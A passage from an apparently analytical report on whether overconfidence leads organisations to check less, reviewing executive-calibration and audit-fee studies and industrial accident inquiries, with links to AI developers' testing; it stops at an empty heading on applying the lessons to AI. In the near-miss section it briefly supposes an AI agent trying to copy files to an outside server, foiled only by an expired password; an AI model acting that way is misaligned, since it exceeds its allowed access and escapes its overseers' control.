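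Spending longer on a mathematics problem is only loosely comparable to checking an AI system, but the effect of the time limit may well carry over. When a developer is racing a rival to release, its staff have little time to divide between testing and other work. If they behave like the students, confidence will reduce testing most when competition is strongest. In a company with time to spare, the same confidence might even increase testing.

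Confident people may also take on more tasks and do each one less well. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues ran an experiment that compared different people rather than the same people over time. Greater confidence lowered motivation and performance quality but increased the number of tasks people took on, apparently because they put less into each one. A confident testing team that behaved this way could report more evaluations while finding fewer flaws.

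Albert Bandura, the best-known researcher on self-efficacy, rejects Vancouver's conclusion. *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) argues that a large body of research, including nine meta-analyses, contradicts it. Beck and Schmidt report that Bandura later attributed the negative results to the methods of the studies that found them.

The two sides may partly be measuring different things. People who have done well in the past tend to be both more confident and more capable, so confidence and performance would be correlated even if confidence had no effect. Beck and Schmidt note that when researchers control for past performance, they often find no relationship between the two, or a negative one. Those findings are more relevant to the claim about AI developers, which is about how confidence affects a company with a given level of skill. But the negative effect seems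 to depend on circumstances such as time pressure, so it may not apply to all confident people.

### How managers think about risk

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed studies of executives, whose decisions involve more money and experience than laboratory tasks. It found that executives were quite insensitive to estimates of how likely the possible outcomes were and focused more on critical performance targets. They also distinguished sharply between gambling, where a gambler has to accept the odds, and taking business risks, where they tended to think that skill and information could improve the odds.

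Someone who feels in control of a risk might pay for a lot of checking, because information can improve the odds. They might also neglect checking because they trust their own skill to deal with problems later. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira reports a survey of seven hundred managers and emphasises how much their decisions depended on personal expertise and perceptions. This suggests that both responses could occur, perhaps within the same company.

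A manager who pays little attention to probability might also not change plans when better evidence changes the estimated risk of a flaw.

The largest body of data on executives' confidence comes from a quarterly survey run by Duke University, in which finance executives predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, the return should land between the two figures 80% of the time.

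In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts, made between 2001 and 2011. The actual return fell within the forecast range only 36.3% of the time. This figure depends heavily on a few unusual years, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. For example, none of the 280 executives surveyed in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range wide enough to include the crash that followed.

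The width of the ranges is more convincing evidence. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range covering the middle 80% of past returns would be 42.2 points wide. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ones for their own companies' projects. But usually only 5% to 8% of those invited responded, and they may not be typical.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues extended the data to 2017 in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020). The return fell inside the executives' range 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24.0% of the time from late 2011 onwards. On average, the executives predicted a return of about 5%, which matched the market's actual return, so they were not too optimistic. Their mistake was overprecision, the third form of overconfidence in Moore and Healy's classification. A developer could similarly be right about how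 its model usually behaves and still allow too little for rare failures.

The follow-up also found that when executives learned they had been wrong, they widened their next range by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from a starting width of 12.3. The adjustment shrank with each miss, from 3.0 points after the first to nothing by the ninth. Executives who had started out worst calibrated widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best calibrated.

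Boutros and colleagues think this is how people would behave if they started out far too sure of their beliefs but updated them logically. Feedback on a share index is also free, prompt and impossible to dispute. A developer's feedback about rare, serious failures is none of these, so it may correct overprecision even more slowly.

These findings concern the executives' beliefs, and the survey did not ask what precautions they took. Ben-David and colleagues found that companies with more overprecise finance chiefs invested and borrowed more, but they could not show that overprecision was the cause. Investing heavily is also different from failing to check.

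### Near misses

Studies of near misses connect experience, perceived risk and choice more closely. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. The NASA participants were therefore as willing as the students to give credit for good luck.

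In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley told some people about a near miss, then had everyone choose between a safer and a riskier option. The people who were told felt that the risk was lower and chose the riskier option more often than those who weren't. This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim about developers, because the experimenters changed what people knew about past luck and observed what they chose. But people made these choices in an experiment, and the studies test a feeling of safety more than a feeling of control.

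Getting through a dangerous situation unharmed is some evidence that it was less dangerous than it seemed, so a little reassurance is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks a system's yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, for an average of 5.5%. After one year without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers the average only to about 5.3%. If the year also included an unexpected close call, the estimate should probably go up.

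How people interpret a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) includes the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. When people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. This happened in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. But people can also become more cautious after a near miss if they interpret it differently.

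AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace health and safety specialists, argues that most people treat near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat them as warnings before then. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy files to an outside server and fails only because a password has expired. An engineer might record that the system remained secure, while a safety specialist might ask what would have happened if the password had still worked.

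Dillon and Tinsley also found that after a near miss, people seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they calculated. A developer's official risk estimate could therefore stay the same while its staff became more willing to release a model without another round of tests.

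## Do firms with overconfident chief executives check less?

Experiments on individuals can't show whether a confident leader makes a whole company check less. Accounting and finance researchers have compared thousands of companies to find out, but their results conflict. Some find that companies with overconfident chief executives pay less for audits and have more worker injuries, while others find higher audit fees and fewer accidents.

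*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models how boards choose and dismiss chief executives. In the model, overconfident chief executives invest too little in producing information, which is a theoretical reason to expect them to check less. Overconfident managers are also more likely than rational ones to become chief executive, although the board fires those who are excessively overconfident. If the model is right, many companies have a leader who is inclined to check too little.

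### Inferring confidence from stock options

Most of these studies infer confidence from what executives do with their own money. Companies often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. An option has "vested" once the executive may use it, and it is "in the money" when the shares trade above the fixed price. A chief executive's career and savings depend heavily on one company, so a cautious one would use profitable options early and put the money elsewhere. An executive who keeps them apparently expects the share price to keep rising.

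The best-known version of the measure is "Longholder", which Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate introduced in 2005. It counts chief executives as overconfident if they keep an option into its final year even though it is at least 40% in the money. Another version, "Holder67", counts those who at least twice hold options that are at least 67% in the money. For example, an option to buy a share for $30 is 70% in the money when the share trades at $51.

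*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists several other reasons to keep an option. An executive who doesn't mind risk may want to defer tax, may have hedged the risk in another way, or may know that the shares are undervalued. Some boards forbid executives to cash in their options. Inside knowledge is probably not the main reason, because executives who kept their options earned poor returns, as *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) notes.

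Kaplan and colleagues also compared the measure with personality assessments. A consulting firm had interviewed candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each and rated them. Sixty-seven of them later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine had lower ratings for listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, among other things. Such people might well take too little notice of a bad test result. But nine is a very small group, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

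The Longholders also scored lower on general ability. If a study finds worse auditing or more injuries under such executives, the cause may therefore be poor management as well as overconfidence.

In Moore and Healy's terms, the measure seems to capture overestimation more than overprecision. Kaplan and colleagues found that it resembled a measure of over-optimistic earnings forecasts but differed markedly from a measure of how precise the forecasts were. The measure also covers the company's prospects as a whole, so a chief executive could be far too hopeful about the share price and still have an accurate view of the risk of an explosion.

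Some researchers instead measure overconfidence by how often newspapers describe a chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious". Another measure counts managers as overconfident if their company's capital spending is above the median for its industry. The median cutoff labels managers at about half of all companies overconfident, including those who invest heavily because they have good opportunities.

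### Audit fees

Listed companies in the United States must have an outside firm audit their accounts, and the fees are public. If overconfident executives see less need for scrutiny, their companies might pay less for audits.

Duellman, Hurwitz and Sun (2015), in *Managerial overconfidence and audit fees*, found this pattern in companies without a strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. Overconfident managers were also less likely to hire an auditor that specialised in their industry. Duellman and colleagues suggest that such managers might want less auditing because they are too sure that their accounts are sound, or because they want to keep auditors away from aggressive accounting. Only the first reason fits the claim about AI developers, because managers who are hiding something already suspect that a check would find it.

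Two other studies found higher fees. In *Counterparty Responses to Managerial Overconfidence*, Hribar, Kim and colleagues (2013) used press descriptions to rate the overconfidence of 974 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 2000 and 2007. Companies with more overconfident chief executives paid higher audit fees. Fees also rose when a company replaced its chief executive with a more overconfident one, so permanent differences between companies are less likely to explain the result.

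The other study, *Managerial overconfidence, ability, firm-governance and audit fees* (Mitra, Jaggi and Al-Hayale, 2019), covers 2003 to 2011, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on corporate governance and financial reporting. Using 12,942 annual observations, Mitra and colleagues found that companies with overconfident managers generally paid higher audit fees. Among these companies, those with strong boards paid 9.3% more than those with weaker boards, or about $182,000 at the average fee. Those with more able managers, judged by how efficiently the company turned its resources into revenue, paid 6.3% less than those with less able ones.

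The higher fees seem to occur mainly at companies with less able managers. The study's estimates imply that overconfidence raised fees by about 5% where managers were below the median for ability. Among companies with managers above the median, those with overconfident managers paid 1% to 2% less than the others, a difference that may well be due to chance.

These results are hard to compare because a fee reflects two things: how much work the auditor does and how risky the auditor thinks the client is. Hribar and colleagues use a standard model in which

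fee = cost of the audit work + the auditor's expected losses from taking on the client

The expected losses come mostly from lawsuits. Suppose an auditor charges $300 an hour, spends 3,000 hours on an ordinary client and adds $50,000 for risk, for a total fee of $950,000. If an overconfident chief executive bargains the work down to 2,800 hours, but the auditor considers the client riskier and adds $130,000 instead, the fee rises to $970,000 even though the auditor does about 7% less checking.

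Higher fees can also mean more checking. Auditors may decide that an overconfident client needs more tests, or a worried board may ask for them. Mitra and colleagues think board demand is the more likely explanation for the extra 9.3% in fees under strong boards. Auditors' hours would be better evidence of checking than their fees. Duellman and colleagues' finding on specialist auditors is easier to interpret than their finding on fees, because the client chooses the auditor.

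The findings may differ partly because of who decides how much auditing a company buys. Liu, Lobo and Yu explain that Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act rests on the implicit assumption that audit committees can set audit fees independently, though critics doubt that they do. If committees do set fees independently, a chief executive's confidence should have less effect on how much auditing the company buys. The auditor's view of the risk would then have more influence on the fee, which could explain why Mitra and colleagues found higher fees after the law passed. It would also fit Duellman and colleagues' finding that fees were lower only where the committee was weak.

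Overconfident executives could also reduce scrutiny by dismissing an auditor who reports bad news. Mindy Kim, an accounting researcher at George Mason University, studied financially troubled companies from 2005 to 2013. She expected overconfident managers to dismiss auditors who issued a "going-concern" opinion, which means the auditor seriously doubts that the company will survive the next year. The managers showed some tendency to do so, but it was not statistically significant across all companies. It was strongest where audit committee members had, on average, served for less time than the chief executive or finance chief.

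Kim also found that companies with overconfident managers were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, unless the managers were highly able. Auditors apparently considered whether the managers' confidence was justified.

### Injuries and accidents

Safety records could show whether overconfidence does harm, regardless of how much a company spends on checking, but two studies of workplace safety reached opposite conclusions. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found more injuries under overconfident chief executives. *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018), a working paper revised in 2021, found fewer accidents. The second study covers about 20,700 annual observations of American companies, up to 2015.

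| | Chen and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Workplace injury rates | Number of industrial accidents, about 0.3 per company per year |
| Result under overconfident chief executives | More injuries | About 2.4% fewer accidents |
| Where the effect was stronger | Companies with centralised decisions or high staff turnover | Accident-prone industries, companies short of cash, states with weak labour laws |
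| Where the effect was weaker | Companies with strong unions or effective governance | Highly unionised states, and the average company after Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Proposed explanation | Heavier workloads and poor safety culture | More investment in equipment and research |

The two results could both be true. The accidents in the second study happened 0.3 times a year, so they must be much rarer than ordinary injuries, which most large companies have every year. A chief executive who expects rapid growth might buy new machinery, which fails less often, and also push staff to work faster, which causes more strains and falls.

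However, the evidence that investment explains the lower accident rate is weak. Overconfident chief executives tend to invest more, and statistical tests in *Safety First!* indicated that this spending accounted for part of the effect. But in the main analysis, companies with higher capital spending had more accidents. That analysis also adjusted for capital and research spending, so the 2.4% difference is between companies that invested at similar rates in the same year. Investment in earlier years might still explain it.

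The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 2.4% comes from a model based on the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents. Another model in the paper, which uses the number itself, implies that companies with overconfident chief executives had about 55% fewer accidents. For companies with low credit ratings, the introduction gives a reduction of 19 percentage points, but the corresponding table gives about 3.6%. The direction of the result is more reliable than any of these figures because it was the same for several measures of overconfidence, including one based on press reports.

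In both studies, unions appear to reduce the influence of the chief executive's confidence. They limit its harm in Chen and colleagues' data and remove its advantage in *Safety First!*, perhaps because they make every company meet a similar standard.

Neither study measured how much the companies checked. Injuries could rise because people work faster, even if the company inspects as often as before. Chen and colleagues' finding of poor safety culture is the closest evidence that these companies check less, but a company can have a poor safety culture for many reasons.

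A third study also conflicts with the idea that overconfident leaders generally neglect their staff. *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?* examines lawsuits brought by employees and finds that overconfident chief executives are less prominent in these cases. It suggests that such executives may look after employees' interests because lawsuits can limit a company's ability to invest. In the checking formula, a chief executive with high expectations for the company would see a larger loss, *L*, from anything that disrupted its plans, and so would have more reason to check.

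Pressure from investors is a rival explanation for injuries. Magelssen (2017) describes research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, which found that companies that met or only just beat analysts' earnings forecasts had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than that of other companies. Managers trying to reach a profit target may increase workloads or cut spending on safety, even if they know the risks.

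Overconfidence and pressure from investors may be hard to separate, because overconfident chief executives tend to issue optimistic forecasts and then have to try to meet them. Karla Johnstone, an accounting researcher, summarises a study of this behaviour in the Wisconsin School of Business' *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (2015). Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts, and had unusually low discretionary expenses, which are costs that managers can cut at short notice. An overconfident chief executive could therefore create the pressure that leads to cuts in safety without overestimating how safe the workplace is.

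### What changed after Sarbanes-Oxley

The strongest evidence that other people can restrain an overconfident chief executive comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and new stock exchange rules required most directors to be independent. Some companies already met these requirements, so researchers could compare them with companies that had to change.

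Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, found that overconfident chief executives invested less and took less risk after the reforms. Their acquisitions turned out better, and their companies' operating performance and market value improved. These changes did not occur at companies that had already complied, which suggests the reforms caused them.

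The 2014 working paper on the same research uses about 22,000 annual observations from 1992 to 2012. Before the reforms, companies with more confident chief executives spent more on capital projects than others in their industry. Afterwards, this extra spending fell by about three quarters.

The chief executives still counted as overconfident under the options measure, so the reforms seem to have changed what they did without removing their overconfidence. Even if independent directors could not correct a chief executive's mistaken belief, they could therefore reduce the damage from it.

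Some of the improvement in operating performance may have been cosmetic. The study that Johnstone summarises found that overconfident chief executives continued to manage earnings after the law, by adjusting the accounts or cutting discretionary expenses to report higher profits. Johnstone and colleagues conclude that this explains at least some of the improvement. Earnings management would not explain the fall in capital spending as easily.

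Lawsuits may also restrain overconfident executives. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, though better governance, such as that required by Sarbanes-Oxley, reduced the risk. These executives appeared to moderate their behaviour after a lawsuit, but lawsuits are expensive and come after the harm.

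The Sarbanes-Oxley studies mostly looked at investment, financial risk and company performance, so they don't show that independent directors lead companies to check more for physical hazards. The restraint might even work against safety. *Safety First!* found that the link between overconfidence and fewer accidents weakened after the reforms, and it suggests this happened because chief executives were investing less.

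### How far this applies to AI companies

These studies are only indirect evidence about AI developers, because they mostly measure optimism about a company's prospects rather than confidence in controlling a system. A leader who expects enormous profits from a model probably also expects it to work, but someone could be very optimistic about the market for AI and deeply worried about its dangers. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the statistical comparisons, which relied on thousands of companies.

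Confidence could affect AI checks more than financial audits. A listed company must have an audit however confident its chief executive is, so confidence can affect only things like which auditor it chooses and how much work the auditor does. AI developers have had much more freedom to decide whether outsiders test their models, although laws such as the one in Illinois reduce that freedom.

AI developers may also lack a safeguard that financial audits provide. An auditor who distrusts an overconfident client can charge more or insist on more tests, and has reason to, because missing a problem could lead to a lawsuit. An outside AI evaluator would have the same reason only if missing a flaw could harm it. It would also need enough access to run extra tests and enough independence to risk losing the client.

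The possible benefit of heavy investment probably doesn't extend to AI developers. A factory that replaces an old machine usually buys one that other people have already tested. An AI developer that invests heavily produces a new model with abilities nobody has measured, so the more it invests, the more it has to check. An overconfident leader might still fund safety research generously if they are also optimistic about what that research can achieve. This would be control optimism in Spinnewijn's sense.

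The research on earnings forecasts suggests another way confidence could reduce checking. Suppose a chief executive promises a new model by June, and engineering problems use up the time set aside for red-teaming. The company may then shorten the tests to meet the date. The chief executive was too confident about the schedule but may have judged the model's risks accurately. Outsiders would see that the company rushed its checks under pressure, but might not realise that it had created the pressure itself.

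The influence of boards seems more likely to apply to AI companies, because many of the studies found it. Firms with overconfident managers paid lower audit fees only where audit committees were weak, and their tendency to dismiss auditors was strongest there. Injuries rose less where governance was effective. Most of this evidence is correlational, and well-governed companies may differ in other ways, but the Sarbanes-Oxley comparison suggests at least some of the effect is causal.

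However, an AI company's directors would face a harder task than an audit committee. Financial auditors follow established standards and report to people who know roughly what sound accounts look like. Directors reviewing a new model may have only the developer's own tests to rely on, and those tests may contain the same mistake that made the chief executive overconfident.

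## What did accident investigations find about companies' belief in their own safety?

Accident investigators read internal emails and old audits and interview staff, so they can often find out what people at a company believed about a particular danger, which studies of chief executives seldom reveal. One of the fullest investigation records concerns BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

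Two inquiries followed. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, looked for the causes, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and holding 370 interviews. It also urged BP to commission a separate review of safety culture at all five of its US refineries. BP commissioned and paid for that review, which was carried out by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel was instructed not to assign blame.

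Both inquiries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

### The explosion at Texas City

Operators restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 pm the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a backup alarm had failed to sound. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack open to the air. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed within 121 feet of the drum that fed the stack.

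Managers knew that the tower's level indicator, a gauge glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them before the restart.

### What earlier checks had found

BP had checked the refinery many times. The CSB describes these reviews, among others:

| Date | Check | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Process safety audit | 9% of recommendations from hazard studies were still open, some of them since 1993 |
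| 2002 | Study ordered by a new site director | More than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years, and a risk of a major accident |
| 2003 | Maintenance review | The part of the refinery that later exploded fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 points |
| 2003 | Company safety audit | Equipment in poor condition, and budgets too small to deal with known risks |
| 2004 | Process safety audit | No design calculations for many relief valves, a problem known for about ten years |
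| January 2005 | Consultants' survey and interviews | "An exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" |
| 15 March 2005 | Safety department's business plan | The refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" |

The last warning came eight days before the explosion.

Some of these checks were shallow. The 2001 and 2004 process safety audits each lasted a week, concentrated on management systems, and did little to verify what people actually did. The auditors came from other BP sites and looked at only a sample of the refinery's units for each topic. Neither audit produced a finding specifically about the unit that exploded.

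The Baker Panel found similar weaknesses across BP's US refineries. It was concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work and BP's reliance on its own staff to do it. Auditors mainly verified that the systems required by law existed, and BP apparently did not use the audits to check whether those systems worked. Problems also recurred, with BP's auditors reporting overdue inspections or tests at at least one of the five refineries every year from 2000 to 2005.

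Even a good audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33% of the actions arising from its investigations of process safety incidents. In the checking formula, suppose a company fixes only a fraction *f* of the serious flaws it finds. The value of a check falls to

*f* × *pd*(*L* − *R*) − *c*

With the numbers used earlier, a check is worth $3.4 million to a company that fixes everything it finds, but loses $0.2 million for one that fixes a third. A company that neglects its audit findings could therefore correctly conclude that more audits would waste money.

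BP's managers responded to the warnings, but mostly by addressing the wrong problems. The 2002 study recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mainly on shared infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks. It also proposed a further study of what the process units needed, which BP never did. In 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found four common weaknesses, including poor leadership and poor management systems. The head of refining and marketing chose to focus on another of the four, that people broke basic safety rules.

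The Texas City refinery therefore put its effort into training and discipline. In 2004 its staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people behaved at work. These observations did not usually cover process safety, so they had little chance of finding the danger.

### How low injury rates misled BP

BP judged safety mainly by the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Its version counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to a visiting executive, but releases of hazardous material from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these releases but didn't use them to judge its managers. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. It counted for 10% of the bonus, while cost measures counted for 50%.

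Injuries happen often enough to measure every year, but explosions don't. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10, but lets its equipment decay until the yearly chance of a major explosion doubles from 2% to 4%. Its chance of going ten years without an explosion falls only from 82% to 66%, so it will probably have an excellent safety record for years while becoming much more dangerous. Counting leaks might reveal the change within a year or two.

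The Baker Panel concluded that BP took falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". According to the CSB, BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved.

That statement describes almost every step from confidence to too little scrutiny, which few other sources do. But the explanation came after the event, and executives might rather say that they were misled by a statistic than that they had gambled.

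After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP acknowledged to the British regulator that injury figures can "provide a false sense of security". Three of its senior engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the same lesson in 2004. The CSB found that many managers, including top executives, still knew little about this lesson.

Reliance on injury rates also misdirected the federal regulator of workplace safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high. It inspected Texas City several times before the explosion, mainly in response to deaths, and failed to identify the danger of a catastrophe. Afterwards it found 301 violations of the most serious kind.

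### Who was confident, and who was cutting costs?

People at BP held different beliefs about the safety of its Texas City refinery. Many who worked there were frightened, and the consultants who surveyed them had never seen such worry among those "closest to the valve". A month before the explosion, the refinery's safety manager wrote that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening".

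The people who were confident about safety were mostly senior executives. According to the Baker Panel, managers combined the figures from different refineries before passing them up, so senior executives did not see each refinery's results separately. The 2004 report to BP's chief executive described real progress on safety in refining and marketing but left out three major accidents at Texas City that year, which had killed three people.

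Even so, two vice presidents responsible for refining attended a presentation in February 2005 on the consultants' findings, the three deaths and the backlog of safety work. The panel concluded that executives either did not receive information about problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively.

BP's board depended on what management told it. The Baker Panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well process safety was working and how well the company thought it was. It judged that the board had not ensured that management ran an effective system. The CSB added that no director was responsible for verifying BP's programmes to prevent major accidents. In a statement on the panel's findings, the CSB said responsibility lay at the top of the company, because when safety culture fails there, it "fails workers far down the line".

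Cost-cutting explains much of what happened, even without overconfidence. In 1999 BP ordered its businesses to cut their cash costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make all of it, but Texas City made nearly all of it. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut. The head of Texas City argued that this was too much for a refinery in such poor condition, and won back less than half. Both managers saw the danger but had trouble getting the money to deal with it.

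The CSB found that cost-cutting, too little investment and pressure to produce had damaged process safety at BP. But the Baker Panel did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs.

Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. The good injury figures of 2004 cannot have caused those cuts, but they may explain why BP's executives did not reverse them despite later warnings.

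### Longford, Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

In September 1998, an explosion at an Esso gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and seriously injured eight. Many people in the state had no gas for 19 days, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. A Royal Commission concluded that neither the operators nor their managers knew enough to deal with the dangers of a pump shutdown. When the pumps would not restart, they did not isolate a flow of cold liquid because nobody recognised the danger, according to Clarke's (2000) summary of the findings.

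Esso had planned a systematic hazard study of the plant that exploded at Longford but never carried it out. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) also lists incomplete investigation of incidents, poor management of alarms and a failure to use process safety indicators. It describes the company as lacking "chronic unease", a habit of expecting trouble. About six months before the explosion, a team from Exxon, Esso's parent company, had assessed the safety management system, but the assessment did not reveal that the hazard study was missing. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote a book about the disaster, includes deficient auditing among its causes.

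Esso's training also gave it misplaced confidence. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, a company's view of its training often differs starkly from what its operators can do in an emergency, and only testing their competence will show the difference. The evidence on cost-cutting is weaker. Barber (1998), in *Esso cut back maintenance before fatal fire*, reported an allegation at a Royal Commission hearing that Esso had reduced maintenance resources every year, but the Commission's main conclusions concerned knowledge and training.

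In July 1988, explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A system of written permits should have prevented this. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that staff often ignored the permit procedure and that senior managers believed it was working because no one had reported problems.

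Occidental did monitor the permit system, but not well enough to discover this. Government inspectors had visited the month before and missed it too, in an inspection that Cullen described as superficial. There was some pressure to produce, since the company kept the platform running during major construction and maintenance work. But the managers' confidence in the permit system was clearly misplaced, because they mistook an absence of bad news for evidence of safety. Cullen recommended requiring every operator to submit a safety case to the regulator, which is one origin of the safety cases that AI developers now write.

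BP also operated the well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the crew ran a pressure test to find out whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and declared the well sound. Neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for interpreting the test. Earlier that day, BP thought the cementing had gone well, so it sent home a team of contractors who could have examined the cement in another way.

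The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The commission noted that many of the risky decisions saved time and money, whether or not that was the reason for them. The crew's own mistake is harder to attribute to saving money, because they would hardly have stayed on the rig if they had thought the well was leaking. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work.

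### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Knowing that a refinery exploded makes some earlier warnings seem more striking to investigators than they did to people at the time. This is less of a problem than usual at Texas City, because the warnings are in documents dated before the explosion. But the CSB selected those documents from more than 30,000. A safety department that wants a bigger budget also has a reason to predict a death, and nobody knows how many other refineries had similar predictions in their files.

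A more serious weakness is that the investigations don't compare companies that had accidents with companies that didn't. Suppose 80 of 100 refineries trust their injury rates too much, and five of the 100 explode, including four of the 80. Investigators would find misplaced confidence at four of the five refineries that exploded. But 76 of the 95 that didn't explode, also four out of five, would have had it too, so in this example confidence is unrelated to the explosions.

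Misplaced confidence of this kind was probably common. The Baker Panel noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates to measure process safety. The US Department of Energy and its contractors had not had a disaster like Texas City, but in a safety advisory about the panel's findings, the department (2007) wrote that they had faced conditions similar to those that preceded the explosion there.

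The panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five BP refineries it examined, including apparent complacency about serious risks, but only Texas City suffered a catastrophe of this size. Texas City also recorded far more escapes of hazardous material, with 607 in 2004. Toledo had 99 in 2005, and none of the other three had more than 17 that year. Texas City was a very large refinery, and sites may have counted escapes differently, but the gap suggests that its physical condition indicated the danger better than its managers' attitudes did.

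Investigators may also find organisational causes because they set out to look for them. The CSB modelled its work on the Columbia space shuttle investigation, which gave NASA's culture as much weight as the technical cause. Clarke estimated that earlier disaster inquiries had spent 80% of their time on technical causes, but that 80% of their findings concerned failures of management systems. If that is roughly right, most of the conclusions about management came from a small part of the work.

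### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied another way an organisation can come to believe it is safe. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until NASA treated it as a normal part of flying. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a breach of safety standards the "normalization of deviance".

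The burden of proof changed along with the standard. NASA had once required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but by the night before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe, and they were unable to do so.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. They were not "amoral calculators", managers who know the risk and accept it to save money or time. Her theory is about misplaced confidence, though schedule pressure helped to produce that confidence.

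In the five years before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators filled the same tower above the range of its level indicator in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half they kept it that full for over an hour. None of them reported this. The stack had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, only two of which the company investigated as safety incidents. Fear, rather than confidence, may explain some of the failure to report, since the refinery's own safety plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

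Normalization can weaken checking without reducing how much of it a company does. Engineers kept inspecting the shuttle's seals and recording the damage, but they stopped treating it as a reason to ground the fleet. In the checking formula, this lowers the detection rate, *d*, because people reading the results won't catch a serious flaw if they no longer consider it serious.

### Applying these lessons to AI

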